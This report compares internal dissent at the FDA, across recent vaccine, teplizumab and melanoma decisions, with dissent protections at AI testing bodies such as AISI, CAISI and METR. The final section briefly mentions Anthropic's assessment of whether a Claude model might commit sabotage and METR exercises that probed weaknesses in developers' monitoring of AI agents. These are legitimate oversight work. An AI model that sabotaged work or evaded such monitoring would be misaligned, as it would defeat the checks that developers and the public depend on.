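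However, the FDA had told Moderna before the trial that it preferred a high-dose vaccine for older participants but that a standard dose "would be acceptable". The objection also did not apply to people aged 50 to 64, so the agency could have reviewed the data and approved the vaccine for that group alone.

STAT, a health news outlet, reported that Prasad had overruled career scientists who were ready to start the review. BioSpace's *FDA’s Prasad Weathers Personal Controversy, Internal Strife Amid Moderna Imbroglio* reported that staff had argued against the refusal at a January meeting and that David Kaslow, who directed CBER's vaccine office, had written an internal memo opposing it. The health department replied that the review team had reached "a diverse set of conclusions".

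Both accounts could be true, since a team can be divided and its director can still be overruled. Without Kaslow's memo, outsiders cannot tell whether half the team agreed with Prasad or only one member did. The department also said Moderna had ignored career scientists' advice, according to BioSpace's *HHS Backs Prasad Amid Moderna Flu Shot Blowback*. That advice concerned the trial's design, so it does not show that those scientists wanted to refuse the application.

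Moderna posted the refusal letter, so outsiders could at least read it. The law firm King & Spalding noted that the director of the review office customarily signs such letters. The director was Kaslow, but Prasad signed this one himself, taking responsibility for the decision instead of making a subordinate sign.

The refusal lasted about two weeks. According to CIDRAP's *Double-reverse*, the FDA agreed to review the application after Moderna proposed full approval for people aged 50 to 64 and accelerated approval for those aged 65 and over, with a further study in the older group. It is unclear why the FDA changed its position. BioSpace's *Makary, Prasad Under Fire as FDA Turmoil Reaches President Trump* cites a Politico report that the president had complained to Makary about the agency's handling of vaccines, but that does not show that he ordered the change.

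The FDA approved the vaccine, mFLUSIVA, on August 5 for people aged 50 and over. Among those aged 50 to 64, it led to 27% fewer confirmed flu cases than the standard vaccine, according to ABC13 Houston's *FDA approves Moderna's mRNA seasonal flu vaccine* (2026). Moderna is to collect data this winter on how mFLUSIVA compares with the high-dose vaccine in older people.

The approval shows that the FDA could deal with the problem during a review, as Kaslow and his staff had reportedly wanted. It does not prove that the criticism of the trial was wrong. A physician who criticized the refusal in NEJM (2026) also found the trial results disappointing.

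### Teplizumab and the voucher council

The best-documented override of this period concerned teplizumab (Tzield), a drug for type 1 diabetes, in which the immune system destroys the cells that make insulin. Sanofi wanted to sell it for recently diagnosed patients aged eight and over. In a June 2026 memo published by the FDA, CDER's acting director, Michael Davis, described how his predecessor, Høeg, had blocked the approval.

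The application had gone through the Commissioner's National Priority Voucher program, which the FDA announced in June 2025. The program was meant to shorten reviews of products that served national priorities from 10–12 months to one or two. Before May 2026, review teams presented a preliminary recommendation to a small council of FDA officials, who discussed and voted on the application.

The director or deputy director of the diabetes division formally had the power to approve this use of teplizumab, but the voucher gave senior officials a chance to stop the approval. Davis wrote that neither Sanofi nor the division had asked for the voucher. That contradicted Makary's claim that review staff had nominated the drugs, according to BioCentury's *Memo details Høeg’s role in blocking Tzield approval* (2026).

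The division unanimously recommended accelerated approval for children aged 8 to 17, a narrower group than Sanofi had requested. In the PROTECT trial, teplizumab had preserved more of the children's C-peptide, a substance the body releases as it makes insulin. The division considered this reasonably likely to predict a benefit, and a trial to confirm that benefit was already underway.

The council discussed teplizumab on October 28, 2025, and on April 1 and 8, 2026. Høeg objected every time. She thought the drug's risks outweighed its benefits, and cited three dangers. FDA staff examined each one and also checked reports of other side effects in children.

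| Concern | Who examined it | What they concluded |
|---|---|---|
| Diabetic ketoacidosis, a dangerous buildup of acid in the blood | The medical and statistical reviewers | Teplizumab probably did not cause the cases |
| Reactivation of the Epstein-Barr virus, which most adults carry | Antiviral specialists, in two consults, and blood cancer specialists, in one | The risk was biologically plausible, and the label needed a boxed warning |
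| Cancer | The safety office, in a consult that Høeg requested | The information on five cases did not show that the drug had directly caused them |
| Other serious side effects in children | The safety office, using US reports from November 2022 to March 2026 | There were no new safety concerns |

The staff agreed with Høeg that the virus could be a real danger, and they proposed a boxed warning about it. Five cases of cancer are too few to establish a risk or rule one out, so the FDA had already required longer studies. Høeg could reasonably have given that uncertainty more weight, especially for children.

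But she did not explain her reasoning in writing. Davis found no written review from her in the administrative file, so he could not compare her analysis with the staff's. She told the reviewers on April 9 that she could not approve the application, five days before the date on the cancer consult she had requested from the safety office. She may have seen a draft, but the file contains no explanation of how the finished consult affected her view.

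On April 21, the FDA told Sanofi that it would miss that day's target date for a decision so that it could hold an advisory committee meeting. None of the staff's reviews had suggested a meeting, though it was a reasonable way to air a dispute about safety, and Høeg might have written up her reasons after the committee voted. Davis canceled the plan on June 12, after Høeg had left, and let the division approve the drug. By then the decision was 52 days late, and nearly eight months had passed since the FDA awarded a voucher meant to produce a decision in one or two months.

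Davis had eight finished reviews and consults in favor of approval and no written argument against it, which made Høeg's override easy to reverse. It also means that if Høeg noticed something important in the five cancer cases, her successors cannot learn it from the file. Prasad's vaccine memos have weaknesses, but a later director could read them and decide which arguments to keep.

Davis was not a neutral judge of his predecessor, but he listed the dates and documents he relied on. He also supported the people who normally had authority to sign the approval. The reviewers won because their written work was still in the file when the leadership changed, not because of a formal appeal.

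The FDA awarded 22 vouchers but none after Makary left in May 2026 (McGovern, 2026, *FDA Reportedly Shelves Commissioner's National Priority Voucher Program*). Liu (2026) reported in November, in *FDA appears to pause controversial speedy review program, complete response letter disclosures*, that the agency had quietly shelved the program and had apparently also paused publishing rejection letters. The health department says the voucher program continues.

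### Replimune's third attempt

While CDER was canceling its teplizumab meeting, CBER was moving toward one on Tudriqev, a melanoma treatment from Replimune that the FDA had already rejected twice. Tudriqev is an engineered virus that doctors inject into tumors. Replimune had tested it with the cancer drug Opdivo in patients whose melanoma had progressed despite similar drugs. About a quarter of the patients improved to some degree (Gardner, 2026, *Replimune rebounds to win FDA approval of melanoma drug*).

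Everyone in the trial took the combination, so there was no comparison group. Carey reported in *Replimune’s rollercoaster* that FDA documents prepared for the July 30 meeting suggested the company's method of analysis had inflated the number of responses. In a randomized trial, generous counting would usually raise the results of both groups, but here it would make the treatment look better with nothing to offset the error.

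The advisory committee nevertheless voted 10 to 3 that the results were evaluable and clinically meaningful (Carey, *Replimune’s RP-1 for melanoma wins over FDA adcom*). A week later, the FDA (2026) granted accelerated approval. Replimune expects results from a larger trial with a comparison group in late 2027.

This looks like an override in the sponsor's favor, but the evidence of one is weaker than for Elevidys. The reviewers who expressed doubts to the committee may have changed their minds after hearing its answer. If they still recommended rejection in August, their superiors overruled them. Otherwise, the FDA asked outside experts to settle a difficult question and accepted their advice.

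### Appealing to the people who made the policy

The written procedures apply equally to strict and lenient reviewers. A scientist who wants a vaccine approved can file a dissent just as Unger did when he wanted a drug rejected. But once a center director has ruled, only the process appeal to the commissioner's office remains.

That appeal looked especially unlikely to succeed under Makary. He had written the COVID-19 vaccine policy with Prasad, and in February 2026 he attended a private briefing on teplizumab with Prasad and Høeg. CBS News reported that Prasad also became the agency's chief medical and scientific officer in 2025, a post that may have included chairing the appeal board. Prasad would have had to step aside in a dispute from his own center, but the rest of the board would still have been judging one of the agency's most powerful officials.

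Høeg lost her post at about the time Makary resigned. Makary's successor, Diamantas, chose Davis and Karim Mikhail as acting directors of CDER and CBER, respectively, according to RAPS's *This Week at FDA*. In November the White House withdrew its nomination of Heidi Overton as permanent commissioner (Gardner, *White House pulls nomination for FDA nominee Overton*, 2026). Support for Overton among Senate Republicans had been wavering, according to Inquisitr's *Sara Brenner to replace Kyle Diamantas as acting FDA commissioner* (2026).

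Sara Brenner, who reportedly intervened in the Nuvaxovid review, is now the FDA's acting commissioner. Health Secretary Robert F. Kennedy Jr. named her on November 30. *MAHA ally Sara Brenner becomes acting FDA chief* (Bettelheim, 2026) describes her as a vaccine skeptic. A reviewer who appeals a center director's decision on a vaccine would now appeal to her office.

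## How much disagreement is recorded and published

The disputes over eteplirsen, aducanumab and the COVID-19 vaccines are well known partly because the FDA published the documents. But three cases can't show how often reviewers and managers disagree, or whose view usually prevails. Researchers have tried to find out by counting disagreements in approval packages, the reviews and decision memos that the FDA releases after approving a new drug.

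### What the law requires

The Food and Drug Administration Amendments Act of 2007 (*110th Congress Public Law 85*) sets the rules for these packages. If a drug contains no active ingredient that the FDA has approved before, the agency must post the package on its website within 30 days of approval. For any other drug, the 30 days start only when the agency receives a third request for the package under the Freedom of Information Act. The package for a new version of an old drug may therefore remain unpublished if few people request it.

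Each package must contain a summary review that gives the conclusions of every discipline, notes any disagreements within the review team and how the team resolved them, and explains any "nonconcurrence with review conclusions". The FDA must publish the summary within 48 hours of approval unless it needs redacting. A division or office director who disagrees with the summary must add a separate review or addendum. The agency names employees who took part in the decision only if they consent.

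The act also wrote into law a rule from CDER's 1996 policy that neither the reviewer nor management may alter a scientific review "once final". Like the policy, the act does not protect drafts.

The publication rule covers only approvals. Prasad's memos on the COVID-19 vaccines came out alongside the approvals he had narrowed. If he had refused to approve the vaccines, the rule would not have required the FDA to publish his reasons or the reviewers' case for approval.

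### One package in four

MacGregor and colleagues examined the packages for 174 new drugs that the FDA approved from 2011 through 2015. They read the summary and the main reviews, then searched the other documents for keywords. They found at least one disagreement in 42 packages (24%). In 12 packages (7%), including ticagrelor's, someone disagreed about whether to approve the drug.

Most of the other disputes were about the terms of approval. Ten packages recorded a disagreement about which patients should get the drug, and 35 recorded one about conditions such as warnings, follow-up studies or label wording. Some packages recorded more than one kind of disagreement.

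The table shows who took part in the disputes. It appears to count each party separately, so the 155 entries in the last column represent fewer than 155 disputes. The middle column leaves out individual reviewers who opposed approval when their discipline as a whole supported it.

| Party | Entries in disputes over approval | Entries in which the party opposed approval | Entries in disputes of all kinds |
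|---|---|---|---|
| Division directors | 9 | 1 | 33 |
| Team leaders | 8 | 4 | 23 |
| Medical reviewers | 6 | 5 | 27 |
| Office directors | 5 | 0 | 19 |
| Statisticians | 4 | 3 | 12 |
| Chemists | 4 | 1 | 4 |
| Clinical pharmacologists | 2 | 1 | 12 |
| Safety reviewers | 1 | 1 | 12 |
| Others | 2 | 0 | 13 |

Medical reviewers and statisticians opposed approval in eight of their ten entries, while division and office directors opposed it in one of their 14. A split like this was almost inevitable because every drug in the sample won approval, so the official who signed the decision had to favor approval or at least accept it. The split is therefore weak evidence that managers push drugs past worried scientists. If directors overruled reviewers ten times to approve a drug and ten times to reject one, only the first ten cases would appear in the approval packages.

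The FDA required a study or a risk management plan for 11 of the 12 drugs whose approval was in dispute. Some of these requirements may have been concessions to dissenters. But the agency often imposes them on new drugs anyway, so the number alone does not show that the dissent had any effect.

### Fewer later safety actions

*US Food and Drug Administration regulatory reviewer disagreements and postmarket safety actions* (Eadie, MacGregor and colleagues, 2023) counted new or stronger label warnings, FDA safety communications and withdrawals for safety reasons among the same 174 drugs after approval. Of the drugs with a recorded disagreement, 38.1% had at least one of these, compared with 62.1% of the rest.

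Those percentages correspond to 16 of 42 drugs and 82 of 132. The relative risk is therefore

(16/42) ÷ (82/132) = 0.381 ÷ 0.621 = 0.61

with a 95% confidence interval of 0.41 to 0.92. If the disputed drugs had needed later safety actions as often as the others, about 26 of them would have had one. Ten fewer did. At the top of the confidence interval, the difference would be only two drugs.

The disputed drugs were also more likely to carry a boxed warning from the start (47.7% against 31.1%). Eadie and colleagues suggest that disagreement may lead the FDA to act early, making later action unnecessary. This is plausible, because a warning that a reviewer successfully argues for before approval doesn't have to be added afterward.

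Boxed warnings cannot explain the whole difference, though. About 20 of the disputed drugs had one, compared with the 13 expected at the other drugs' rate. Even if each of the seven extra warnings had prevented a later safety action for its drug, that would explain only seven of the ten missing drugs. Milder warnings, narrower approved uses or chance might explain the rest.

It is also unclear whether the disputes led to the warnings. For example, the FDA might put a boxed warning on every drug that damaged patients' livers in trials, and those drugs might also tend to prompt disputes about wording or follow-up studies. Disputes and boxed warnings would then occur together even if no dispute had ever changed a label. Attributing the warnings to dissent would require knowing what the managers had planned before anyone objected.

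The FDA's safety actions are also an imperfect measure of harm to patients. A drug that few doctors prescribe will generate few reports of side effects, and officials who have already rejected a reviewer's concern may be slow to admit that it was right. Many disputes had nothing to do with safety. Marciniak's main objection to ticagrelor was that the evidence of benefit was unreliable, and no later warning about side effects could have settled that.

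The drugs' ages do little to explain the finding. Newer drugs had less time to accumulate warnings, but disagreements were only slightly more common among them. MacGregor and colleagues' list shows disagreements in about 22% of the packages from 2011 to 2013 and 26% of those from 2014 and 2015.

The result is evidence against treating any recorded disagreement as a sign that a drug will cause trouble later. It is much weaker evidence on whether reviewers were right when they lost an argument over a specific danger. A better test would list each risk that a reviewer raised and managers played down, then check whether the FDA later warned about it.

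### What the packages leave out

The 24% figure is probably a minimum. MacGregor and colleagues could count only written disagreement, and staff who "align" with a decision under Equal Voice may leave little record of their doubts. Both studies also looked only at drugs that the FDA had approved, and neither covered disputes that started after approval, such as those over Graham's study of Vioxx, Mosholder's analysis of antidepressants and Marciniak's rereading of RECORD.

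Surveys can uncover disagreements that nobody recorded, but only if people answer them. In 2002 the HHS inspector general surveyed 846 CDER reviewers, and about 47% replied. Of those, 18% said they had felt pressure to approve a drug, or recommend approval, despite reservations about its safety, effectiveness or quality. In 2006 the Union of Concerned Scientists, an advocacy group, sent questionnaires to 5,918 FDA scientists and received 997 replies (17%). About 18% of respondents said someone had asked them, for nonscientific reasons, to leave out or alter information or conclusions in a scientific document.

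The 18% figures match by coincidence, since the questions were different. If none of the people who didn't respond had such an experience, the true shares would be about 8% in the first survey and 3% in the second. People with a grievance are more likely to answer an advocacy group, but frightened people may not answer at all, so the true figures could be well above these minimums. Even 8% would be about 70 reviewers. However, both surveys predate the 2007 law.

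### How often the FDA follows its advisory committees

Advisory committee votes are a less one-sided sample, because the committees consider drugs the FDA later refuses as well as those it approves. *Association of Advisory Committee Votes With US Food and Drug Administration Decision-Making* (Daval, Teng and colleagues, 2023) compared 298 votes on prescription drugs between 2010 and 2021 with what the agency had done by November 2022. The agency had acted in line with 262 of them, or 88%.

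Zhang, Schwartz and Ross (2019) found somewhat less agreement, 78%, across 376 voting meetings from 2008 through 2015, not all of them about drugs. They reported that when the FDA departed from a committee's advice, it was stricter than the committee three times out of four. Daval and colleagues reported the opposite for new drugs, with the FDA more often approving one after a negative vote than refusing one after a positive vote. Most of this contradiction is due to a difference in how long each group waited before counting outcomes.

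| Votes on new drugs | One year after the vote | By November 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| Committee favored approval, FDA had not approved | 22 of 149 | 5 of 147 |
| Committee opposed approval, FDA had approved | 8 of 66 | 20 of 60 |

After one year, the FDA was stricter than the committee in 22 of 30 departures from its advice (73%), almost exactly the share that Zhang and colleagues found. By November 2022 it was more lenient in 20 of 25. Companies often come back with more data after the agency turns down a drug, and the median time from a negative vote to eventual approval was 700 days. In many of these approvals, the FDA was therefore not rejecting the committee's advice, which concerned weaker evidence.

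The FDA seldom asked the committees to look at the new evidence. Daval and colleagues found only eight repeat votes, all on new drugs and all followed by approval. Three of those drugs (cangrelor, droxidopa and flibanserin) are among the 12 whose approval packages record a dispute over approval, so the agency sometimes sought a second outside opinion on a drug its own staff disagreed about.

The 88% agreement rate may overstate the committees' influence. Members may simply predict the FDA's decision, and Daval and colleagues also mention the possibility that the agency arranges meetings to favor the answer it wants. In the Ketek and antidepressant cases, managers did keep important internal concerns from the committees.

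The number of committee meetings on drugs also fell, from 50 in 2012 to 18 in 2021. Daval and colleagues cite an earlier study in which the share of new drugs that went to a committee before approval fell from over half in 2010 to 6% in 2021. The share fell even though the 2007 act requires the FDA either to send each new drug to a committee or to explain in its decision letter why it did not.

### Integrated reviews

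In 2019 CDER began to merge the disciplines' separate reviews in approval packages into one. *Evaluating integration in collaborative cross-disciplinary FDA new drug reviews* (Bugin, Lotrecchiano and colleagues, 2021) describes the process. Before accepting an application, the review team meets senior managers to identify the main issues together. It then holds a joint meeting on each issue with every discipline that has a relevant view.

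The FDA made the change because staff and outsiders complained that the separate reviews repeated one another and paid too little attention to the issues that decided whether a drug should be approved. But MacGregor and colleagues questioned whether the agency would keep publishing its disagreements, as the law requires. Matthew Herder, who worked on both counting studies, raised legal objections in a separate 2020 article with Doshi and another colleague.

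An integrated review can comply with the wording of the law on disagreements if its summary reports them honestly, but it makes unannounced disagreements harder to find. When reviews are separate, readers can see that a statistician judged a trial a failure and a medical reviewer judged it a success, even if neither mentions the conflict. In a joint document, readers learn of the conflict only if one of the reviewers insists on including it.

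The evidence for integrated reviews is thin. Bugin and colleagues compared two applications they had picked at random from 60 recent ones. The team for Rinvoq, an arthritis drug, had written separate reviews, and the team for Tauvid, an agent for brain scans, had written a joint one. The researchers interviewed six members of the first team and seven of the second, and traced how each discipline's work fed into the conclusions. They concluded that joint reviews can ensure more integration than separate ones.

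Two cases cannot establish much, especially when one is a treatment and the other is used for imaging. Bugin also led the FDA program that introduced the new reviews. A larger problem is that integration is a poor measure of a review's quality, because a team also becomes more integrated when it talks its statistician out of a valid objection. Bugin and colleagues do report that at a public workshop in 2020 the FDA acknowledged concerns about reviewers' independence and about how visible their disagreements would be.

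The joint meetings are easier to defend than the joint document. During the year of work on aducanumab, the neurology staff stopped inviting the statisticians to meetings, and a required meeting on each issue would have made it harder to leave them out. CDER could keep the joint meetings and still have each discipline sign and publish its own conclusions, though this would involve some of the repetition that the FDA wanted to remove.

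Someone could repeat MacGregor and colleagues' count using packages from after 2019. A large fall from 24% would be worrying but hard to interpret, because early meetings might resolve real disagreements or discourage reviewers from recording them. Interviews with the reviewers would help distinguish these effects.

### Letters about rejected drugs

When the FDA has refused a drug, outsiders have usually had to rely on the sponsor's account. In 2015, FDA researchers compared 61 complete response letters with the companies' press releases. The letters gave 687 reasons for not approving the products, and the press releases mentioned 93 of them, or 14%. Josh Morrison, head of the advocacy group 1Day Sooner, recounts this history in *An Incomplete Response*, published in Life Science Leader. An FDA task force proposed publishing the letters in 2010, but the agency did not act on the proposal.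 Scott Gottlieb, a later commissioner, said the obstacle was the staff time needed to redact the letters.

In July 2025 the FDA released more than 200 letters about applications from 2020 to 2024 and called this "radical transparency". The release mainly made the letters easier to find. According to RAPS, they were already in the agency's database, where readers had to look them up drug by drug.

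In a second release that September, the FDA published 89 letters about pending or withdrawn applications and promised to release future letters promptly. This was a real change; Wicks and Butler (2025) noted in *Radical Transparency, Act II* that the public had never had access to such letters for unapproved products. One letter concerned Replimune's melanoma treatment, so investors and patients could read the FDA's objections for themselves.

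The letters are much less useful for finding dissent. Reviewers do not use them to record that they would have approved the drug, and the FDA does not have to publish the reviews behind a refusal. This gap matters more now that appointed leaders have blocked products that reviewers supported. The public learned how Høeg had stopped teplizumab from a memo her successor published about reversing the decision.

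In April 2026 an unnamed drug company petitioned the FDA to stop publishing the letters, BioSpace reported. The company also asked for a procedure that would give sponsors notice and ten days to contest a release. Eva Temkin, a lawyer at Arnold & Porter, argued that releasing letters about unapproved drugs breaks the agency's regulations, according to Eglovitch (2026), in *Expert*.

The companies have a reasonable complaint about procedure. Dickos and Butler (2026), in *CRL Release Update*, point out that the FDA had long treated these letters as exempt from disclosure and changed its position without asking for public comment. Giving sponsors a short period to identify trade secrets would answer much of this complaint, provided that they could not use it to delay a letter indefinitely. It would also partly address Gottlieb's problem, since sponsors know best which details are secret. FDA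 staff would still have to check that companies were not also trying to hide embarrassing findings.

The health department told Fierce Biotech in July that it had paused the release of complete response letters in April. Within days, the FDA posted 14 more letters and said it would continue, Fierce Biotech reported. BioCentury's *FDA to shore up legal basis for CRL disclosures* (2026) reported that the administration planned to propose a rule in October to give the releases a firmer legal basis. On November 12, Liu reported that the FDA appeared to have paused them again.

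## Protecting disagreement inside AI testing bodies

When the FDA approves a drug with a new active ingredient, the law requires it to publish a summary of its staff's disagreements. No comparable law covers the bodies that test AI models. These bodies are younger and much smaller than the FDA, and most get access to a model before its release only because the developer agrees.

### What a dissenting tester can do now

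The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), part of the British government, and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department, both rely on agreements with developers to test their models. In a written answer of December 3, Chris Elmore told the House of Commons on behalf of the Foreign Office that AISI "continues to test the world's most capable models prior to their deployment" (UK Parliament, *USA*, 2026). Both bodies usually publish results under the institution's name, and both share findings with the developer so that it can fix problems. The detailed terms on what a developer may keep out of a public report do not appear to be public.

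The EU's AI Act gives the European Commission, acting through its AI Office, the legal power to demand documents from the makers of general-purpose models, evaluate the models itself or through outside experts, and order a company to restrict or withdraw a model. A panel of independent scientists can also alert the office to a dangerous model, which gives outsiders a way to raise a risk that the staff have played down.

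METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, has no legal powers. In November 2026 it published *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, about the company that makes the Claude models. The suggested citation lists only METR as the author, so a reader cannot tell which employee reached which conclusion.

| | AISI | CAISI | EU AI Office | METR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
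| Name on the findings | Usually the institute's | Usually the center's | The Commission's, for formal decisions | METR's |
| Access to models | By agreement | By agreement | By law | By agreement |
| Power over a release | None | None of its own | The Commission can restrict or withdraw a model | None |
| Public procedure for internal dissent | None known | None known | None known | None known |

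METR does have an informal custom of researchers publishing opinions that their colleagues reject. The FDA lacks this custom, or at least permits such publication only with a disclaimer and a wait for clearance. At METR, for example, Thomas Kwa posted an analysis of how much AI speeds up Anthropic's researchers, and told readers that "others at METR disagree" and that no second person had checked the math.

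This works only for arguments that rest on public information. Under the confidentiality policy that METR (2026) described in February, only the researchers directly involved know about an unreleased model, and they refer to it by a codename. A tester who thinks colleagues have misjudged that model cannot post about it, and most of the organization does not know enough to offer a second opinion.

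### Who the whistleblower laws cover

CAISI's staff are federal employees, so the Whistleblower Protection Act covers them, as it does FDA reviewers, and they may also take concerns to Congress. The drug law's criminal provision on trade secrets does not apply to them, but the general ban on federal employees revealing confidential business information does. Testers who work for an intelligence agency come under separate, narrower rules.

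In Britain, the Public Interest Disclosure Act 1998 protects civil servants, including AISI's, who disclose information that they reasonably believe shows a danger to someone's health or safety. The Act does not protect a disclosure that is a crime, as it may be under the Official Secrets Act. Civil servants can also complain to the independent Civil Service Commission if someone asks them to break the Civil Service Code, which requires them to set out the facts accurately. This is the closest thing AISI's testers have to an appeal outside their chain of command, but the commission judges conduct and would be poorly placed to decide whether a test of a model was sound.

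European Commission officials have their own staff rules, which protect them if they report serious wrongdoing internally or to the EU's anti-fraud office. If that fails, they can go to the president of the European Parliament, among others. People who work for AI companies can report AI Act violations through an anonymous channel that the AI Office opened in November 2025, and since August 2026 the EU's whistleblower directive has protected people who report such violations. The directive also covers contractors and their staff, so it may protect some outside evaluators.

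California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, is narrower. It protects employees of frontier AI developers only if their job is to assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents. They can report to the state attorney general, a federal authority or certain people inside the company. The report must concern a violation of SB 53 or a danger arising from a "catastrophic risk", meaning one that could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to over $1 billion in damage. Large developers must also give these employees an anonymous way to report internally.

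METR's staff do not work for a developer, so SB 53 does not appear to cover them. California's general whistleblower law would prohibit METR from punishing an employee who reported a violation of law to the authorities, but a risk rating that is too low usually violates no law. Senator Grassley, who had pressed the FDA about Graham and Mosholder, introduced the AI Whistleblower Protection Act in May 2025. It would cover contractors as well as employees, and would protect reports that a company had failed to respond to a substantial and specific danger. It is unclear whether the bill would cover evaluators who take no money from the company.

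All these laws cover only retaliation by an employer. An independent evaluator has at least as much reason to worry that the developer will cut off its access, and no whistleblower law prevents that.

### METR's disagreements with Anthropic

METR has publicly criticized Anthropic several times, and the company's control over the evidence mattered more each time. In March 2026, METR reviewed Anthropic's report on whether its model Claude Opus 4.6 might commit sabotage, and examined each of the report's five redactions (METR, 2026). Anthropic had labeled four as protecting intellectual property. METR thought one of the four was only commercially sensitive, but concluded that revealing any of the five passages would have done the company some harm without adding much to the public's understanding of the risk.

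In May, METR (2026) was harsher about another Anthropic report, which covered the risks of letting AI automate AI research. "We do not think the report adequately supports its conclusion," its reviewers wrote. Among other things, they objected that Anthropic had relied on a staff survey with too few respondents and badly framed questions. According to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, the reviewers tried to mark where nonpublic evidence had influenced them, but did not examine whether Anthropic was right to leave that evidence out.

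The largest review began in August. METR sent a small team, equivalent to roughly 2.5 full-time employees, into Anthropic for eleven weeks and interviewed company staff about fifteen times, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). The team wanted to find out how much AI was speeding up the company's own research. If models help build their successors, a company may move from one generation to the next faster than outsiders can check.

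Anthropic had already estimated the speed-up in its August risk report. According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), the public version called the speed-up significant "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, which METR could read, the company's central estimate was just below 2. The company thought that estimate was more likely too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 from one of the private indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative.

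The public sentence was true, and Anthropic had some reason to expect the real figure to be lower. But 1.97 is only 1.5% below 2, and nobody can measure this quantity nearly that precisely. METR later said it would not be surprised if the true figure were nearer 1.3 or 3. A reader of the public version would have thought Anthropic knew the figure was below a doubling, when the company was unsure.

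In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published on November 5, METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from its July models was low, but disagreed about the early warning threshold in the company's policy, which METR thought those models might plausibly have crossed. Five days later, Anthropic said in an amended securities filing that it had met its safety policy's threshold for AI-accelerated progress. It based this on its expectations for future models and its overall rate of progress, not on what it had observed from current models, so it did not concede METR's point about July. Still, METR's review had been closer to Anthropic's eventual position than Anthropic's public report had been.

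### What the redactions hid

For the main assessment, Anthropic could redact any nonpublic information. METR had the right to disclose that the company had done so, and whether its findings depended on the redacted material. The findings did depend on it, and Anthropic removed more than half of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it could help other developers move faster. METR published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. According to Bot Mutiny, the evidence it could not discuss included key intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts.

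The public evidence consists mainly of scores on an index of benchmarks. Since October 2025, these scores have risen 1.9 times as fast as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Other methods of analysis give 1.1 to 2.9, and including other companies' models gives 1.4. An outsider could defend either 1.4 or 2 from these figures. METR settled on about 2, partly because of evidence that outsiders cannot see.

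Brinsa attributes the estimate to "most METR staff who worked on the assessment", which suggests that at least one of them did not share it. If so, the redactions may hide the reasons for that disagreement too. The statistician's dissent on aducanumab was on page 246 of the FDA's briefing document, but readers could check his numbers.

METR had used similar terms in a pilot study of Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI earlier in the year. The companies could decide which nonpublic evidence METR disclosed but had no editorial control, according to backlist's *METR's first Frontier Risk Report*. The restriction did little harm in that case. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) stated that, except where the report noted otherwise, no redacted information had been important to its conclusions. The November subject was probably just more sensitive, because competitors would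 most like to have the facts that best show how fast a company is improving its models.

Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but was writing in a personal capacity, had set out a better standard six weeks earlier in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026). Cotra accepted that outsiders must trust evaluators not to lie, but argued that they should not have to trust evaluators' judgment on difficult scientific questions, as readers had to trust METR's in November. If evaluators publish their evidence and methods, other scientists can tell which evaluators are competent and which are too friendly to the company.

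Liam Byrne, who chairs the House of Commons committee on business and science, also asked Anthropic for the full report. The company refused on December 4. White (2026), in *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic*, broadly agreed with METR's conclusions and conceded that the redactions made it "hard for others to verify METR's work". Byrne (2026), in *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic*, replied the same day that commercial secrecy was a reason not to publish the material but did not prevent the company from showing it to a committee in confidence. He asked for it by December 11. Byrne's argument is stronger, because legislators can read a document without giving it to the company's rivals. FDA reviewers may take a drug company's secrets to Congress for the same reason.

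### Signed findings and written reasons

Several authors have proposed learning from the FDA, mostly from its power to approve products. The Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research organization, argued in *Safe before sale* (2023) that developers should have to prove to a regulator that their models are safe. Carpenter and Ezell, in *An FDA for AI?* (2024), were more doubtful, partly because the product a regulator would approve is hard to define. The AI Now Institute came closer to the subject of dissent in *Lessons from the FDA for AI* (2024), crediting much of the FDA's strength to doctors, insurers, whistleblowers and others who catch what the agency misses. None of these papers includes a plan for handling disagreement among testers, so the effects of the FDA's dissent rules in an AI testing body have to be inferred from the drug cases.

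AI testing bodies could most easily borrow the 1996 rule that nobody could alter a reviewer's signed review. Each tester, or each small group responsible for one kind of risk, would sign a conclusion before the director gave an opinion. The order matters because Woodcock told her staff what she thought of eteplirsen before she had seen their draft reviews, and at least one staff member then kept quiet. The testing body could still publish under its own name and, like the FDA, identify staff only with their consent.

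AI testing bodies could also close the main gap in the 1996 policy, which did not protect drafts, by keeping every draft along with the test logs. Testing software can log every prompt, response and score automatically. A later reader could then see, for example, that a tester had changed "moderate risk" to "low risk" after a meeting with the developer. If the change was justified, adding a sentence to explain it would do no harm.

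A director who overrules a tester should write down which results he or she discounted and why. This would take an hour or two. Without such a note, Høeg's successor could not weigh her reasons for blocking teplizumab. Under FDA policy, decision-makers should also give dissenters enough notice to appeal. This would be worth copying in AI testing bodies, since a tester who first sees the director's reasons when the result is published sees them too late to respond.

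The rule should protect testers who think a model is safer than their superiors do. In June 2026 the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, which returned on July 1 (*The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System*, Lawfare, October 2026). A government tester who considered those models safe enough would have been in much the same position as the FDA scientists whom Prasad overruled on vaccines.

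### Who could hear an appeal

At the FDA, an appeal moves up through several levels of management, but an AI testing team may have almost none. METR's *Updates* page describes an exercise in March 2026 in which a single employee spent three weeks looking for weaknesses in Anthropic's systems for monitoring its AI agents, so there was no teammate to disagree. For a similar exercise at OpenAI, which METR reported in October, METR and Redwood Research, another nonprofit, supplied one person each, so neither could have dissented anonymously.

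Small testing bodies have reason to send appeals outside the organization. AISI and CAISI, for example, could hear each other's appeals. They have tested models together, both know how to protect secrets, and neither reports to the other's government. METR has a partnership with AISI and might take part as well. Developers would have to accept the outside reviewers when they signed the access agreement, because a company that has just received a favorable rating has little reason to give another skeptic access.

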